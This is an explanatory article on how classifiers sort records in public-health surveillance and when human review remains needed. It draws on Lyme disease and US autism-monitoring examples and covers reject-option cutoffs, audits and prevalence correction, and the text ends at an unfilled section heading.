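# Automated screening in public-health surveillance: what machines can sort and what experts must still review

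## What a surveillance system counts, and who decides

Public-health surveillance is the continuing collection and analysis of health data to guide public-health action. Health departments use it to count cases of disease, injury and other harm, to spot outbreaks, and to see whether prevention works. Most of the data come from laboratory results, hospital notes, school evaluations, death certificates, news reports and other records made for another purpose. Trained reviewers have traditionally read these records and decided which ones to count. Depending on the system, the reviewers are clinicians, nurses, cancer registrars, coders or epidemiologists.

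In some surveillance systems, a classifier now sorts the records first, and people then read only some of them. A classifier is a program that assigns each record to a category, usually based on a score. How much of the reading a health department can safely leave to the classifier depends partly on how it uses the results. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists uses as different as acting immediately on a single case, following a disease over many years and deciding where to spend money.

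### Cases and patients

A doctor who makes a diagnosis works out what is wrong with one patient, in order to treat that patient. Patient screening, such as a mammography programme, tests people who seem well to find those who need a diagnosis. Surveillance staff usually never meet the patient. They work from a record and check it against a case definition, the written criteria that a record must meet before they count it. The CDC describes case definitions as uniform criteria that let officials count consistently across jurisdictions, and it tells healthcare providers not to diagnose patients with them. (Automated screening of records, despite the name, belongs with surveillance: the program sorts documents and examines nobody.)

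A case definition can combine symptoms, laboratory results and circumstances such as place and time, and it often has levels of certainty. One example is the definition for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. On an older Maryland Department of Health form, the *MARYLAND LYME DISEASE (LD) CASE REPORT FORM*, a confirmed case required either the typical expanding rash, at least 5 cm across and diagnosed by a healthcare provider, or a late symptom with laboratory evidence of infection. A probable case required a provider's diagnosis and confirmatory laboratory evidence. A positive laboratory report with no clinical information counted only as a suspect case.

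A doctor could reasonably treat a patient for Lyme disease even if the patient's 4 cm rash did not meet the surveillance criterion. Conversely, Maenner, Yeargin-Allsopp and colleagues (2016), in *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm for the Surveillance of Autism*, noted that about 20% of the children who met the US autism network's surveillance criteria had no autism diagnosis or classification already on file.

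### From a laboratory report to a published rate

Suppose a laboratory in Maryland finds antibodies to the Lyme bacterium in a patient's blood. Under the older rules, the laboratory sent the result to the local health department, where staff contacted the patient's doctor for the missing clinical facts. Copying the relevant facts from medical records into a surveillance form or database is called abstraction. Staff then compared the completed record with the case definition and classified it as confirmed, probable, suspect or not a case (Rutz, Hinckley and colleagues, 2013, *Exploring the Use of Diagnostic Codes as an Alternative Approach*). The state sent selected details of the case, without the patient's identity, to the CDC, which added up the cases and divided them by the population. For 2022, the result was 62,551 cases, or 18.9 per 100,000 people.

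The adding and dividing take almost no effort. Experts spend their time on the middle of this sequence, much of it on records that never become cases. Connecticut's health department processed 87,174 Lyme reports between 1996 and 2007, according to *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease, Connecticut, 1996–2007*. Of the 79,896 that remained after staff removed duplicates, they classified 41.9% as cases and 32.9% as non-cases, and could not get enough information to classify the other 25.2%. Reports that came in through mandatory laboratory reporting were lost to follow-up most often, at about 41%. Other systems need fewer telephone calls but more reading. In the autism network, clinicians spent an average of 45 to 60 minutes on each child's evaluations.

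A health department can cut this work without a classifier. *Lyme Disease Surveillance Using Sampling Estimation* describes a system New York State built in 2007 to estimate county Lyme disease counts from a sample of reports. A much larger change took effect nationally in January 2022, when a revised case definition allowed places with a high incidence of Lyme disease to count cases on laboratory evidence alone. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which develops the national case definitions, made the revision with the CDC. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues compared the first year's figures with the 2017–2019 average in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*. Reported cases rose by 68.5% nationally. In Massachusetts, which had earlier adopted its own workaround for the heavy caseload, reported cases rose from an average of 144 a year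 to 5,052.

The method of counting Lyme disease cases had changed, but the risk of catching the disease probably had not changed much. The new figures were easier to compare between states but harder to compare with earlier years. The date the illness began was known for 67.8% of the earlier cases but only 4.8% of those in 2022. Antibodies can also persist for months or years after treatment, so some of the newly counted patients may have had an old infection and a different current illness.

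Iceland's Lyme disease surveillance took automatic submissions from medical records, with no clinical or laboratory information attached. *Comparison of national surveillance systems for Lyme disease in humans* reports that the data were so unreliable that it was unclear whether the disease was present in the country at all. Removing the reviewer can therefore change what a case count means as well as what it costs to produce, whether a classifier or a new rule takes the reviewer's place.

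### Measuring how well a classifier does

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, usually human reviewers' decisions on the same records. The table shows 1,000 invented records, of which the reviewer counted 100 as cases.

| | Reviewer: case | Reviewer: not a case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: case | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Classifier: not a case | 20 | 880 | 900 |
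| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rejects, here 880 of 900, or 97.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of records classified as cases that are true cases, which also happens to be 80% with these invented numbers.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on the proportion of records that are true cases. If only 20 of the 1,000 records were true cases, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 16 of them and wrongly add about 22 others. Its positive predictive value would drop to 42%.

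A classifier's sensitivity is measured only on the records that reach it, while the sensitivity of the whole surveillance system is measured against all cases, including those nobody reported. Better sorting cannot recover unreported cases, and there can be many of them. The CDC's page *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data*, updated in September 2026, gives more than 80,000 reported cases a year, compared with an estimate of 476,000 people treated, based on insurance claims. That estimate may be too high, since billing codes do not always reflect a confirmed diagnosis.

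Researchers also report simple agreement, which in the table is 96%. This sounds better than it is. A program that rejected every record without looking would agree with the reviewer 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the reviewer and the classifier each label 10% of records as cases. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of records, with both choosing "case" for 1% and "not a case" for 81%. They actually agree on 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, which is the score of the program that rejects everything.

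Kappa can also measure agreement between two human reviewers. Clinicians in the autism network agreed with each other on 90.7% of records, with a kappa of 0.80. Their raw agreement was lower than the 96% in the table, but their kappa was slightly higher. At the network's Georgia site, about half of the children under review were cases, and with an even split, two reviewers would agree by chance only about half the time.

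### When the reference standard is wrong

If two trained clinicians disagree on about one record in eleven, at least one of them is wrong on each of those records. Reviewers get tired, read criteria differently and work from incomplete files. A classifier trained on their decisions learns from some mistakes, and researchers who score it against similar decisions will sometimes mark it wrong when it is right.

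Maenner and colleagues concluded from this that a program trained on clinicians' decisions was unlikely ever to agree with a clinician more often than another clinician would. Many researchers have likewise treated agreement between people as a ceiling on a model's performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed with simulations that a model can exceed the agreement between the people it learns from, even when they are inconsistent, if it is reasonably well suited to the pattern in the data.

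Simple arithmetic makes the result less surprising. If two reviewers are each right on 90% of records, make mistakes independently, and have only two possible answers, they agree on 82% of records, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A program that is always right would agree with either reviewer on 90%. That is higher than the reviewers' rate of agreement with each other, but the program would still appear to be wrong on one record in ten.

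This also makes superiority hard to demonstrate. A program that had learned one reviewer's habits, including the bad ones, could score higher against that reviewer than a perfect program would. If every reviewer misread the same criterion, a program would score higher by repeating the mistake. Agreement alone therefore cannot show whether a high score reflects accuracy or copied errors.

To show that a program is more accurate than the reviewers, researchers need something beyond the reviewers' ordinary decisions, such as a definitive laboratory test or a panel that settles disputed records. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) describes a statistical method for tasks where nobody can observe the truth. It estimates an upper bound on the average human annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, and it supports a claim of superiority when the model's lower bound exceeds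 the human upper bound. For most surveillance records, it is safer to claim only that the program agrees with reviewers about as well as they agree with each other.

### Three jobs for a classifier

The most cautious use of a classifier is to discard clear non-cases. Reviewers read all the remaining records and can throw out any non-cases the program let through, but they don't see the cases it wrongly discarded. This approach can still save a lot of reading when cases are rare, as in the invented table, where 900 of the 1,000 records are non-cases.

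A health department can also let the program accept obvious cases as well as reject obvious non-cases. Maenner and colleagues suggested this for autism records. Scores above 0.80 or below 0.20 would be "safe bets", while a record scoring 0.50 would go to a clinician. False cases can then enter the count without anyone reading their records. Either arrangement is semi-automated surveillance, because the program settles some records and people decide the rest. The number of errors depends on where staff set the cutoffs, and staff need to check random samples of the settled records to estimate it.

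The last job a program can take on is deciding every case, so that no person reads individual records before they enter the count. Lee, Maenner and Heilig (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning algorithms for the surveillance of autism*, argued that if the program alone produces the rate, the total number of cases it reports may matter more than its accuracy on each child. If experts still read the difficult records, calibration becomes more important, meaning that about 80% of the records scored 0.8 should be cases. Otherwise, reviewers who rely on the scores will read the wrong records.

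### Errors in a count and errors about a person

In the table, the classifier was wrong about 40 people, but it and the reviewer each reported 100 cases. The 20 cases the classifier missed and the 20 it wrongly added cancelled out, so the published rate would be identical.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result in real autism records from Georgia, using the methods of the time. The program with the highest average accuracy, a type of support vector machine, matched the clinicians on 87.6% of test records. It missed more cases than it wrongly added, so it reported 526 cases on average where the clinicians had found 549. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, matched them on slightly fewer records (87.1%) but reported 552 cases, which made it the better choice for estimating prevalence.

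A system can follow a trend even if its errors don't balance. German and colleagues pointed out that a system that misses many cases can still track a disease, as long as it misses a fairly constant share of them. But the balance can shift even when the program stays the same. When true cases in the invented records fell from 100 to 20, the same classifier would have reported about 38, nearly double the real number. Errors that cancel in the total may also not cancel within particular groups, making a disease look too common in one district and too rare in another.

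None of this helps when a record leads somebody to act. German and colleagues described states where a public-health nurse promptly investigates every reported case of hepatitis A and refers contacts at risk for preventive treatment. A false case wastes the nurse's time. A missed case leaves a family unprotected, and the wasted visit across town does nothing to make up for it. In Kentucky in 1983, health officials who actively asked for hepatitis A reports found nine more cases than they would have found by waiting. Treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven further infections. Nine records would hardly show in a national rate. (Lyme disease does not spread between people, which is one reason that health departments could afford to stop investigating each report.)

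Staff sometimes reasonably accept many false cases. After the anthrax letters of 2001, health officials in New Jersey, Delaware and Pennsylvania asked clinicians to report suspicious illnesses. *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* records 98 reports that met the criteria for anthrax of the skin, 26 of which warranted further testing. None was a new case. One to three epidemiologists read the reports every day, and two or three physicians followed up with the clinicians. The reports would have been useless as a yearly count, but they were worth reviewing because a missed case could have been fatal.

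Penalties also raise the stakes by giving the person or institution that a record concerns something to lose. The CDC warned in an earlier edition of its case definitions against using them as the sole criteria for reimbursement standards. If a hospital's payments depend on how many infections it reports, a false case costs that hospital money, and a missed case at another hospital does not offset the loss.

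## How a classifier's score decides which records a person reads

Semi-automated surveillance usually gives each record a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with two cutoffs that staff choose in advance. The program rejects records that score below the lower cutoff, counts those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a reviewer. To audit the program, staff also read a random sample of the records it settled alone.

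### What a score means

Many programs produce scores that are not probabilities, even though a score such as 0.8 looks like one. For example, the raw output of a support vector machine is a record's distance from the program's boundary between cases and non-cases.

To check calibration, staff group labelled records by score and compare each group's average score with its share of true cases. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 records with scores near 0.03 and find 80 cases. The scores understate the probability, and discarding every record that scores below 0.05 would remove this group even though 8% of its records are cases.

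A common repair is Platt scaling, which Lee and colleagues suggested for the support vector machine they tested on autism records. It fits an S-shaped curve to labelled records:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Fitting picks the values of a and b that best match the labels. This normally keeps the records in the same order but corrects where their scores fall relative to the cutoffs. Lee and colleagues also recommended judging such probabilities by measures like the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case). A record scored 0.8 has a squared gap of 0.04 if it is a case and 0.64 if it isn't, so a lower Brier score is better.

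A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups of records. If two hospitals send equal numbers of records scored 0.8, and 95% of those from one hospital are cases but only 65% of those from the other, then 80% are cases overall and the scores look perfectly calibrated. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that using a single cutoff means assuming a score is equally trustworthy everywhere. Staff can set separate cutoffs for each group or recalibrate the scores, but both require more labelled records.

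A score doesn't have to be as accurate for routing records as for estimating a rate, because it only has to put each record on the correct side of a cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the upper cutoff is 0.80, a record is routed the same way whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the cutoffs.

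### Deriving the cutoffs from costs

The usual way to choose the cutoffs is Chow's rule, which grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and refusals to read, and looked for the system with the lowest expected weight.

For surveillance, let R be the cost of reviewing a record, M the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false one. Let p be the probability that the record is a case, and assume that the reviewer is always right. Rejecting the record unread then costs pM on average, because the program misses a case with probability p. Counting it unread costs (1 − p)F. Review costs R whatever the answer, so it is the cheapest choice when both pM and (1 − p)F exceed R, which means:

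R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Suppose a missed case is as bad as 20 reviews and a false case is as bad as 10. The cutoffs are then 1/20 = 0.05 and 1 − 1/10 = 0.90.

| Probability of a case | Cost of rejecting unread | Cost of counting unread | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4R | 9.8R | R | Reject |
| 0.40 | 8R | 6R | R | Review |
| 0.96 | 19.2R | 0.4R | R | Count |

For a disease like hepatitis A, where a missed case can lead to more infections, M might be 200 reviews. The lower cutoff would then fall to 0.005, and people would have to read many more of the low-scoring records. The middle band disappears if R/M and R/F add up to 1 or more, because reviewing a record then takes so much effort relative to the harm of an error that it is always better to accept the program's best guess.

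The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a pair of cutoffs how serious each kind of error is assumed to be. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) uses such relations this way. The cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.80 that Maenner and colleagues suggested for autism records would make sense if a missed case and a false case were each five times as bad as having to do a review. A health department that considers a missed case worse than that should lower the 0.20 cutoff.

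Putting numbers on M and F is hard. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the losses may come in different units, as hours of a nurse's time and missed infections do. Staff can instead set the highest error rate they will accept among the automatic decisions and let the program decide as many records as that allows. Or they can limit the share of records that the program may pass to a person, as in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Franc and colleagues proved that setting M and F, limiting errors and limiting workload all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks records by the expected loss from deciding them automatically and sends those above a threshold to a person; only the threshold differs.

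Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and a classifier's estimates never are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in these estimates worsen the trade-off between misclassifying records and sending them for review, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. Staff can start with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90, test nearby pairs on labelled records not used to train the classifier, and keep the pair with the lowest total cost.

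### A worked example with 10,000 records

Suppose a health department uses these cutoffs on 10,000 invented records.

| Score band | Records | True cases | Who decides | Cases reported | Wrong records |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | Program rejects all | 0 | 60 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 1,000 (40%) | Reviewer reads all | 1,000 | 0 |
| High | 1,500 | 1,440 (96%) | Program counts all | 1,500 | 60 |
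| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 | | 2,500 | 120 |

Reviewers read a quarter of the records. The department is wrong about 120 people but still reports the right total, because the 60 missed cases and 60 false ones cancel out.

This arrangement takes 2,500 reviews. The missed cases are as bad as another 1,200 reviews and the false ones as bad as 600, which brings the total to 4,300. Having a person read every record would take 10,000 reviews. Having a person read none would be as bad as at least 16,800 reviews, because the program would have to guess in the middle band.

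A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between workload and error. Coverage is the share of records that the program decides alone. Selective risk is the error rate on those records, weighted by severity if some errors matter more than others. The example gives three points on such a curve.

| Bands the program decides | Coverage | Records reviewed | Wrong records | Selective risk | Cases reported |
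|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low only | 60% | 4,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 2,440 |
| Low and high | 75% | 2,500 | 120 | 1.6% | 2,500 |
| All three | 100% | 0 | 1,120 | 11.2% | 1,500 |

In the last row, the program rejects the whole middle band because fewer than half of those records are cases. The curve is nearly flat up to 75% and then climbs steeply, so the last quarter of the reading is most worth paying people to do. Researchers comparing two classifiers prefer the one whose curve is lower at the coverage the department can afford. But the curve does not show the total number of cases. Having people read the high band as well would halve the number of wrong records but leave the count 60 cases short.

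Now suppose a milder form of the disease appears, and doctors describe it in words the program associates with non-cases. The share of cases in the low band rises from 1% to 3%, and nothing else changes. There are now 2,620 true cases, of which 180 are in the low band. The department still reports 2,500, which is 120 too few.

The routine output would not reveal this, because the program rejects as many records as before and the reviewers see the same middle band. Chow's rule would not change the decision either, since 3% is still below the 5% cutoff and leaving each of those records unread still has the lowest expected loss. A cutoff that makes sense for each record can still produce a total that drifts from the true one, and staff will find out only by reading some of the rejected records.

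### What an audit of 300 records can detect

If staff read a random 300 of the 6,000 low-scoring records, they should find about 3 cases at the original rate and about 9 at the new one. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small counts.

| Cases found in 300 | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval | Missed cases implied in 6,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0 to 76 |
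| 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 20 to 174 |
| 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 95 to 336 |

Finding 9 cases in an audit is good evidence that the rate has risen above 1%. But if the true rate is 3%, about one audit in five will find 6 cases or fewer by chance, and its interval will still include 1%. Staff could then reasonably conclude that the rate had not risen. Auditing four times as many records would roughly halve the width of the interval. A department that audits every month can also pool the results, but it will then notice a change later.

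Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out missed cases. The rule of three, a quick approximation, puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 1%, which would still mean 60 missed cases. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies the same methods to a food-ordering chatbot whose automatic quality check caught none of 23 defects that human review had confirmed. With so few defects, the check's true sensitivity could still have been as high as 13% or 14%. Even that would be poor for a quality check, but an audit that found no missed cases among 23 rejected medical records would not be reassuring, because a similar share of all the rejected records could still be missed cases.

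The high band needs its own audit because its errors are records wrongly counted as cases. Reading another 300 records from that band would raise the total reviewed to 3,100, or 31% of all records. A department that reports a 75% saving in work without doing any audits has left out some of the necessary review.

### Correcting the count

Once staff know how often the program errs, they can correct the total without finding every wrong record. The classic method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The reported share of cases, q, consists of the true cases that the system finds plus the non-cases that it wrongly adds. If θ is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

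q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The invented classifier reported about 38 cases when only 20 of 1,000 records were true cases. With its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97.8%, the formula gives 0.0156 / 0.7778, or 2%, which matches the 20 true cases. The correction works even if the disease has become much rarer since the classifier was tested, provided sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

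In the 10,000 records, the whole workflow had a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 99.2% before the milder disease appeared. If staff still use those figures in the formula after it appears, with 2,500 reported cases, the estimate is also 2,500 cases. But sensitivity has fallen to 93.1%, so the estimate misses 120 cases unless somebody measures sensitivity again and uses the new figure. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) suggest that the lack of suitable figures for sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the method.

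An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much a corrected prevalence estimate can depend on a small validation study. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Edwards and colleagues took the test's accuracy from another study, in which it wrongly flagged one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of the 32, and about −1%, which is impossible, if it had flagged two. A Bayesian correction, one of the approaches in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, can rule out negative estimates, but it can't supply the missing information about the test.

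When cases are rare, most flagged records may be false positives, and a small error in the specificity can make the prevalence estimate badly wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers harmful material online, also warns about uneven errors. If the classifier makes more mistakes on the riskiest items, for example, correcting the estimate with error rates from a convenient set of examples will give the wrong result.

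The estimator also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because its denominator, Youden's J, approaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with language models that grade other models' exam answers. J was 0.52 when one grader marked a model's mathematics answers but only 0.09 when the same grader marked another model's biology answers. In one subject, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was better. A health department risks the same error if it corrects two counties' figures with error rates from only one of them.

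In the extreme case, the program flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can then recover the true rate from the program's output, because the output contains no signal.

A department with a current random audit can avoid sensitivity and specificity altogether. It adds the missed cases that the audit implies and subtracts the false ones. Suppose the audits find 9 cases among 300 low-scoring records and 12 non-cases among 300 high-scoring ones:

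2,500 + (6,000 × 9/300) − (1,500 × 12/300) = 2,500 + 180 − 60 = 2,620

This is a band-by-band version of prediction-powered inference. The basic form takes the program's overall rate and subtracts its average error in a random audit. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and, in large samples, varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. A refined version gives the program's labels less weight when they are poor predictors of the human labels, which limits the harm a poor classifier can do.

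Adding back the audited errors is the better choice here, but an audit of 300 records limits the precision of the corrected estimate. The 95% interval around 2,620 extends about 120 cases in either direction, so it just reaches the uncorrected figure of 2,500. The method fails if the audit predates the change, or if staff audit the records that are easiest to obtain or look suspicious and then treat them as a random sample. It also carries over any mistakes the auditors make. If errors are so rare that the audit finds none, the correction is zero.

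Neither method identifies the 180 people whose cases the program missed, so neither helps when somebody has to act on each case.

### Other ways to choose records for review

A score between the cutoffs usually indicates an ambiguous record. For example, the doctor may never have written down when the symptoms began, and more training data will not help with that. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous records from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can give a novel record a score of 0.01 and be badly wrong, because most classifiers learn what separates cases from non-cases, not what a normal record looks like. A separate filter can compare each record with the training data and send unfamiliar ones to a person, whatever their score. The filter might have caught the milder disease in the example if the doctors' wording was unusual enough.

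Another approach is to run several models and have a person review the records on which they disagree. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tried this on 300 patient messages. The models sorted each message into self-care, a routine appointment, urgent review or emergency care. Across five pairings of language models, the two models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time. Even for the pair with the most accurate agreements, about a quarter of all messages would have received a wrong label without anyone reading them.

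Models that learn from similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. When the models agreed on self-care, they were fairly reliable, but when they agreed on urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. The models were small or inexpensive, the task was harder than applying a yes-or-no case definition, and the two researchers who set the correct answers did not have clinicians check them, so the percentages may not carry over to surveillance. A department would still need to measure how accurate agreement is for each label before trusting it.

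A program can also learn when to abstain, as a model in use at cancer registries does. Training penalizes wrong answers and, less heavily, abstentions, so the model learns to abstain where it would probably be wrong. This can work better than adding cutoffs to a finished classifier, because the model doesn't have to learn to classify records that it will pass to reviewers anyway. However, an abstaining model is harder to adjust. If half the reviewers leave, staff can change a cutoff in a minute, but they may have to retrain an abstaining model.

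Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels. Staff run the program on labelled records it was not trained on and note the score it gives each correct label. If they want the set to include the correct label 95% of the time, they find the score that about 95% of those correct labels reach. For each new record, the program keeps every label that reaches that score. It assigns the label if only one remains, and sends the record to a reviewer if both or neither remain.

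The method works with any classifier, and its guarantee holds on average as long as new records resemble the labelled ones. A change like the one in the worked example breaks it. The guarantee also applies to all records together, not to the settled ones alone. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 records keep both labels. One of the two labels must be right, so all 500 permitted errors could fall among the other 7,500 records, which nobody reads. The error rate on those records would then be 6.7%, even though the overall rate would still be the permitted 5%.

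Staff can ask a language model how confident it is, but its reply is generated text and need not match how often the model is right. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, label their messages and state its confidence. They picked 40 of the high-confidence labels that looked like clear examples, checked them, and kept 34, or 85% (95% interval: 71% to 93%). In the 300 test messages, which were not selected for confidence, they kept 62%. The stated confidence may therefore have carried some information, although picking clear examples probably improved the result. At the costs in the worked example, a label that is right 85% of the time would still go to a reviewer. Newer models may do better or worse, so staff would have to repeat the test each time they changed models.

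An expression of doubt is also useless if the routing program ignores it. The language model that checked conversations in Zhang and colleagues' chatbot noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220. The automatic check passed all 220 because its developers had never connected it to the notes.

Researchers often test these signals in simulations that assume the reviewer is always right. Zhou and Li did this for their pairs of models. Their best result rose from 0.46 for the better single model in the pair to 0.71 with review, on a measure that weights the four labels equally and has a maximum of 1. They call this an upper bound because the messages sent to a person are disproportionately hard. The 10,000-record example also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they were right about 90% of the middle band, they would add 250 errors to the program's 120.

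## Autism records in the United States: clinicians, an algorithm, then a new rule

The CDC began counting autistic children in metropolitan Atlanta in 1996, and since 2000 it has funded a wider system, the Autism and Developmental Disabilities Monitoring (ADDM) Network. The network's sites, most of which cover part of a state, count autistic 8-year-olds every two years. No laboratory test can identify autism, so staff work from what doctors, psychologists and schools have written about each child.

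For counts up to 2016, clinicians employed by the network read those descriptions and decided each case. CDC researchers showed that a classifier could reproduce most of the decisions, but the network did not adopt it. Starting with the 2018 count, the network changed the case definition so that no clinician or classifier had to judge a child's behaviour.

### How clinicians reviewed a child's record

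Each site asked clinics for the records of children with certain billing codes, and schools for the records of children in certain special education categories. Trained abstractors searched the files for any of 35 signs, including particular behaviours and suspected diagnoses. If they found one, they copied word for word the descriptions of behaviour from all the child's developmental evaluations into a single record.

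A clinician then marked the passages that matched criteria in the standard American manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and decided whether the whole pattern fitted autism. The clinician could count a child whom nobody had diagnosed, or reject a diagnosis that the file did not support. The CDC chose this method because local practitioners might describe autistic behaviour without recognizing it as autism. *Comparison of 2 Case Definitions for Ascertaining the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Maenner, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 64% of the children counted for 2000 had an autism diagnosis, school classification or billing code on file.

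A second clinician reread at least 10% of the records to check consistency, along with any record the first clinician was unsure about. In 2002 the network introduced a shorter review for children who already had a diagnosis. This cut their average review time from 47 minutes to 20, but applied to only a fraction of all the children reviewed.

The number of evaluations to review grew much faster than the number of cases. Clinicians at the Georgia site reviewed 1,152 evaluations for 2000 and 9,811 for 2010, more than eight times as many, while the prevalence reported by the network rose by 120%. The 9,811 evaluations belonged to 1,450 children, and at the usual 45 to 60 minutes per child, reading their records once would take about 1,100 to 1,450 hours. The network needed at least four years to publish a given year's figures.

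### A forest of word counts

Maenner and colleagues trained their program on the 2008 Georgia records, which covered 1,162 children, 601 of them cases. They combined each child's evaluations into one text, reduced the words to their stems and ignored the order of the text. They kept the 13,135 terms, each one to three words long, that appeared in at least 3% of the children's files. A term got more weight if it appeared often in a child's file and less if it appeared in many children's files.

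To see which terms mattered, the researchers replaced each term's values with random ones and measured how much accuracy fell. The final version used only 90 terms. The most important was "autism", followed by phrases containing that word and mentions of symptoms such as poor eye contact.

The classifier was a random forest of 3,000 decision trees. Each tree classified a child by applying a series of tests to the weights of the terms, and the child's score was the share of trees that classified the child as an autism case. Because slightly fewer than half of the children in the 2008 data were non-cases, Maenner and colleagues moved the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.483.

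They tested the program on the 1,450 children from 2010. Preparing the text took about three minutes, and classifying all the children took one second.

| | Both said autism | Only the program did | Only the clinicians did | Neither did |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 633 | 75 | 121 | 621 |
| Median number of evaluations | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Median age at first evaluation, in months | 40 | 41 | 53 | 53 |
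| Autism diagnosis or school classification on file | 92.3% | 36.0% | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Clinician asked for a second review | 11.4% | 64.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |

The program agreed with the clinicians on 86.5% of the children, with a kappa of 0.73. (The article's text gives 195 disagreements, but the counts in its table add up to 196.) Sensitivity was 84.0%, specificity 89.2% and positive predictive value 89.4%. The program would have scored a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case about 93% of the time.

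The clinicians agreed with each other 90.7% of the time, about four percentage points more often than the program agreed with them. The comparison is slightly uneven because the program was compared with final decisions that sometimes reflected two clinicians' views, but the gap was small for a program given only 90 terms. Its accuracy was about the same in 2010 as in 2008, although two years at one site is a short test. Maenner and colleagues warned that a new edition of the DSM might change the words evaluators used, and that clinicians would have to keep checking some records by hand.

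### Which children the program missed

The 121 children whose cases the program missed had a median of three evaluations, compared with seven for the children it found, and their first evaluation came about a year later. They were also less likely to have a recorded IQ of 70 or below (14.9% against 35.4%).

The program's sensitivity varied most with whether somebody had already identified the child as autistic. Based on the percentages in the table, 638 of the clinicians' 754 cases had a diagnosis or school classification on file, and the program found about 584 of them, or 92%. The program relied heavily on the word "autism", and it found only about 49 of the other 116 or so, or 42%. Its overall sensitivity of 84% doesn't show this difference. The CDC had created the clinician review largely to find children with no diagnosis or classification on file.

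The program was also more likely to err on cases that clinicians found doubtful. Clinicians had asked for a second review of about half the children on whom they and the program disagreed, compared with about a fifth of the others. If clinicians had read only the files with middle scores, as Maenner and colleagues proposed, they would therefore probably have caught many of the errors. But in about 94 of the 196 disagreements, the first reader had not asked for a second review. An undiagnosed child with three short evaluations could also score very low, and then no clinician would see the file.

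Zamzow (2017), in *Algorithm automates efforts to estimate autism prevalence*, reports that outside experts were fairly relaxed about the errors. Maureen Durkin, a population health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought missing a few cases would hardly affect the prevalence estimate and the network could probably start using the approach fairly soon. Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist at Oregon Health and Science University, wanted tests at other sites first and suspected the program might be worse at identifying girls. Maenner said the program was not meant to replace clinicians.

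### Correcting the prevalence estimate

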